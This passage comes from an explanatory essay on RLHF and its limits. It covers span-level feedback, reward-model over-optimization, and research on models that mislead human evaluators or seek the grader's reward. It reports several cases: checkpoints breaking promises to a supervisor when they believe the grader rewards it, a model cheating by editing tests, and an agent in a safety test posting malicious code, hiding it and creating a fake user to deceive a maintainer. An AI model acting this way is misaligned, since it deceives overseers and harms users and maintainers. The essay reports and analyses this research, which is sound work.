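Researchers have since tried marking longer spans of text. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked labelers to mark irrelevant or repetitive parts of long answers and sentences with factual errors. When information was missing, labelers marked the whole answer and pointed to the source sentences that contained it. The team trained a reward model for each kind of error and used all three with PPO. The resulting policy made fewer errors of every kind than one trained on ordinary comparisons. Marking errors took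 labelers about as long as comparing answers, roughly six minutes per question. Labelers seldom agreed on an error's exact boundaries but agreed fairly well on which sentence contained a false claim, which suggests that single tokens are too small a unit.

Wu and colleagues kept reinforcement learning and gave it more frequent rewards. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) came closer to nostalgebraist's proposal by dropping reinforcement learning. Labelers marked the spans they liked and disliked in 277 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and gave their reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, and a DPO-like method used each pair of consecutive versions as a comparison. Labeling this way took only 9% longer than choosing between two answers.

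Human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 points on the rating scale used in chess, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time. The margin of error was wide enough that the true gap could be close to zero. Part of the gain may come from the rewriting, which gives the model a better answer to learn from instead of just a complaint. But a model fine-tuned to imitate the rewritten answers did no better than the original, much as Rafailov and colleagues had gained little from fine-tuning on preferred summaries. Plain DPO sometimes failed badly on pairs that differed by only one edit, so the team used a variant.

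Labelers in this study almost never marked exactly the same spans. CH-Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that tastes vary, since nobody had asked the labelers to mark every fault. It still means that an unmarked token isn't necessarily good, which complicates any method that trains directly on the marks.

Language models can now do some of the marking. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found that the models agreed only moderately with skilled people on tasks such as finding translation errors, but made mistakes at a similar rate and cost much less. In *Text2Grad* (2025), a reward model writes a critique and marks the good and bad spans, and human reviewers agreed with its marks on summaries 86% of the time. Automated marking would make feedback on spans affordable at scale, but the policy would again be trained on a learned model's judgments instead of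 directly on people's, which nostalgebraist had hoped to avoid.

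## What does the result show about RLHF as a way to align AI?

nostalgebraist's post is about a method and the evidence for it. It makes no general claim about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, so whatever it implies on that subject is an inference. OpenAI's team did have alignment in mind. Stiennon and colleagues write that longer-term worries about misaligned AI were part of their motivation. A summarizer that makes up a fact does little harm, and anyone can catch the mistake by reading the original. The team expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be harder to spot and more dangerous. Summarization was practice for those systems, and the team wanted to extend the method to tasks where people can't easily judge the output, perhaps by training other AI systems to help with the judging.

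The post distinguishes collecting preferences from maximizing a score. The reinforcement learning half of RLHF does the maximizing and works with any score, so whether the result is good for people depends on the reward model and the labelers whose choices trained it. RLHF can therefore align a policy only as far as the reward model's scores track what people want, including on outputs unlike any the reward model has seen. Stiennon and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that someone could use human feedback to make a model more persuasive and manipulate people's beliefs. They also write that where people disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' own judgments are probably the wrong standard.

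### Over-optimization

To test how far they could optimize a policy before the reward model's scores stopped being useful, the OpenAI team trained several policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with the labelers' judgments.

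The samples that nostalgebraist laughed at come from the far end of this range. One ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls", and most of the others end similarly, though they still convey the gist of each post, such as a landlord who won't repair a fridge. OpenAI's published policies were far from writing like this. The policy that wrote these samples had a KL divergence of about 250 from its supervised baseline, compared with 14 and 18 for the final policies. At the $\beta$ of 0.05 used in the main runs, a divergence of 250 would reduce the reward by 12.5 points, compared with a typical reduction of 0.7 for the finished 6.7B policy.

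The reward model that scored these samples had also been trained on very little optimized text, and the samples were far outside its training distribution. Its training data included summaries from one PPO policy, with a divergence of 1.8, and from best-of-N sampling, with a divergence of at most 3.2.

The final reward models also made mistakes on text much more ordinary than the over-optimized samples. The team took summaries from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3B reward model scored the altered summary higher about two times in three. Most of its training posts were about relationships, where such a question often belongs, so the model had probably learned to treat a request for advice as a sign of quality. The over-optimized samples may be an extreme version of the same error, since nearly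 all of them end with a plea for help.

A larger reward model fixed some errors and worsened others. The 6.7B model scored the original story summary higher 74.5% of the time. But when given a post's title and the same title written twice, it favored the single title only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the 1.3B model.

Within the range of optimization that OpenAI used, the reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7B supervised baseline, the 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. On pairs from the finished policy, these rates fell to 62.3% and 60.4%. The drop in the reward model's agreement is therefore not clear evidence of over-optimization, since labelers also agreed less with one another, presumably because the policy's summaries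 of the same post were harder to tell apart.

ROUGE, an automatic metric based on word overlap, did no better than chance at predicting which of the finished policy's summaries people preferred. When the team used best-of-N to optimize for ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with the reward models. A learned reward model is an imperfect target, but it was a much better one than ROUGE, which researchers had been using.

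### The puzzle of the fixed reward model

nostalgebraist noticed that an earlier result seemed to rule out OpenAI's design. A 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, had introduced the general approach with agents in simulated environments. It reported that training the reward model on feedback collected in advance could cause "bizarre behavior", and concluded that people had to keep giving feedback as the agent learned. Yet in 2020 each policy trained against a fixed reward model and wrote sensible summaries. nostalgebraist didn't know what to make of this.

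A commenter suggested that the KL penalty was enough to explain why a fixed reward model worked in 2020 but failed in 2017, since the 2017 work didn't seem to have one. nostalgebraist agreed, adding that the rude samples would themselves count as bizarre behavior. The commenter who had used OpenAI's earlier code to generate music objected that the "original paper" did have a KL penalty, but was referring to OpenAI's 2019 paper on language models. Since the 2019 work also had the penalty, it can help explain the difference from 2017 but not why the 2020 results were better than those of 2019. The participants attributed that improvement to better labels and larger models.

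The KL penalty is a good but probably incomplete explanation. It keeps a policy close to a model that already writes acceptable summaries, and the 2017 agents had no such model because they learned from scratch. OpenAI's feedback was also not entirely static, because the comparisons included summaries from earlier PPO policies. In 4,037 of them, both summaries came from a policy with a KL divergence of 19 from the baseline, slightly more than that of either final policy. The final reward models had therefore been trained on text about as heavily optimized as the text they would score. In effect, OpenAI alternated between collecting feedback and running reinforcement learning, in a few large batches.

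This makes the 2020 result weaker evidence that one can train a reward model once and then optimize against it indefinitely. The method worked when the policy's outputs stayed close to those people had already given feedback on.

### When people misjudge the answer

In all these failures, the reward model mispredicts what labelers would choose. RLHF can also fail when the reward model predicts their choices correctly but the labelers are wrong. This risk is small for summaries of short Reddit posts, because a labeler can read the whole post, but it is greater for answers to harder questions.

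*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied question answering and programming. It concluded that training on an imperfect reward had taught models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

To check that the reward was responsible, the team also trained models on a perfect one, given only when an answer was correct or a program passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward didn't encourage good explanations, so the models' explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

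People's approval was therefore a poor guide to correctness, because they accepted some wrong answers and doubted some right ones. A better reward model wouldn't fix this, since it would only predict the same mistaken approval more accurately. Testing on labelers who supplied no training data, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, wouldn't fix it either if those labelers made the same mistakes. The models in this study are old, but the problem comes from the difficulty of judging answers, and people now ask AI systems to do much harder work.

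### Models that aim to please the grader

In 2020 the worry was that a policy would happen to find text that the reward model overrated. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It requires a model to have beliefs about its grader and act on them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's summarizer did this. To produce the rude samples, it only had to learn which words raised the score.

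Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that pursues the grader's reward and a model that follows its developers' intentions act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. The documents never described how an AI system behaved, so neither copy had an example to imitate.

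The team then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used a given style. Let $p$ be how often the style appears when the model believes that the grader wants it and the developer doesn't, and $q$ how often it appears under the opposite beliefs. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

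They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether it conflicted with OpenAI's leadership, users or an invented European law. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gap changed comparatively little, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

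A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

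In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at a similar rate before reading the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. But it mostly kept its word if it thought the grader wanted that, even when it believed that the company's leadership didn't. A second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

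Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted this model's choice of one coding style by an average of 86 percentage points across the three conflicts involving the grader, compared with 33 for the original model.

The results are striking, but they come from a single o3 run and mostly from short tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. An automated process scored the model's code, whereas RLHF uses a model of people's preferences. The experiment is therefore evidence about maximizing a score, the part of RLHF that developers have since scaled up. It doesn't show that RLHF on summaries or conversations has the same effect.

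The result exposes a limit of the 2020 evaluation and of any evaluation like it. OpenAI's labelers judged the summaries a policy wrote. A reward-seeking model could do very well on such a test because it has learned to give judges what they want.

### Christiano's defense and his warning

One argument for RLHF is that imitation needs good demonstrations, which for some tasks take great skill or a long time to produce. Stiennon and colleagues expected reward modeling to work better for such tasks, since people can often judge work that they couldn't easily do themselves. They also suggested that a car trained to imitate human driving might be much less safe than one trained on people's preferences about driving.

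Paul Christiano, who led the team behind the 2020 paper, later defended this line of research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people evaluate a model's actions and train it to produce ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble and perhaps fail completely, because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate and a system that behaved well in training might later turn on people too quickly for them to respond. He also rejected the idea that any progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. On this view, the 2020 experiment was a reasonable first step because researchers needed to get the simple version working where judging is easy before they could study harder cases.

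Critics of RLHF research say that it did harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano replied that it mattered little commercially, since imitation worked nearly as well. A commenter on Christiano's essay found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter credited that success mostly to RLHF and guessed that it led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. They were disagreeing about nostalgebraist's question of how much RLHF adds to imitation, but with higher stakes. InstructGPT's clear win over its supervised baseline supports the commenter's view, although InstructGPT also had much more data.

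Christiano has since become much more worried. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people couldn't stop them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people. Christiano added that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

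Christiano's main example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software project. The agent then hid what it had done and created a fake user to persuade the project's human maintainer that the request was reasonable. The agent treated human judgment as an obstacle, but the test doesn't show that RLHF was the cause. The three-year forecast is Christiano's own judgment, and it rests on much more than the faults of one training method.

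In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano expects that improving graders and stopping models from exploiting them will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.
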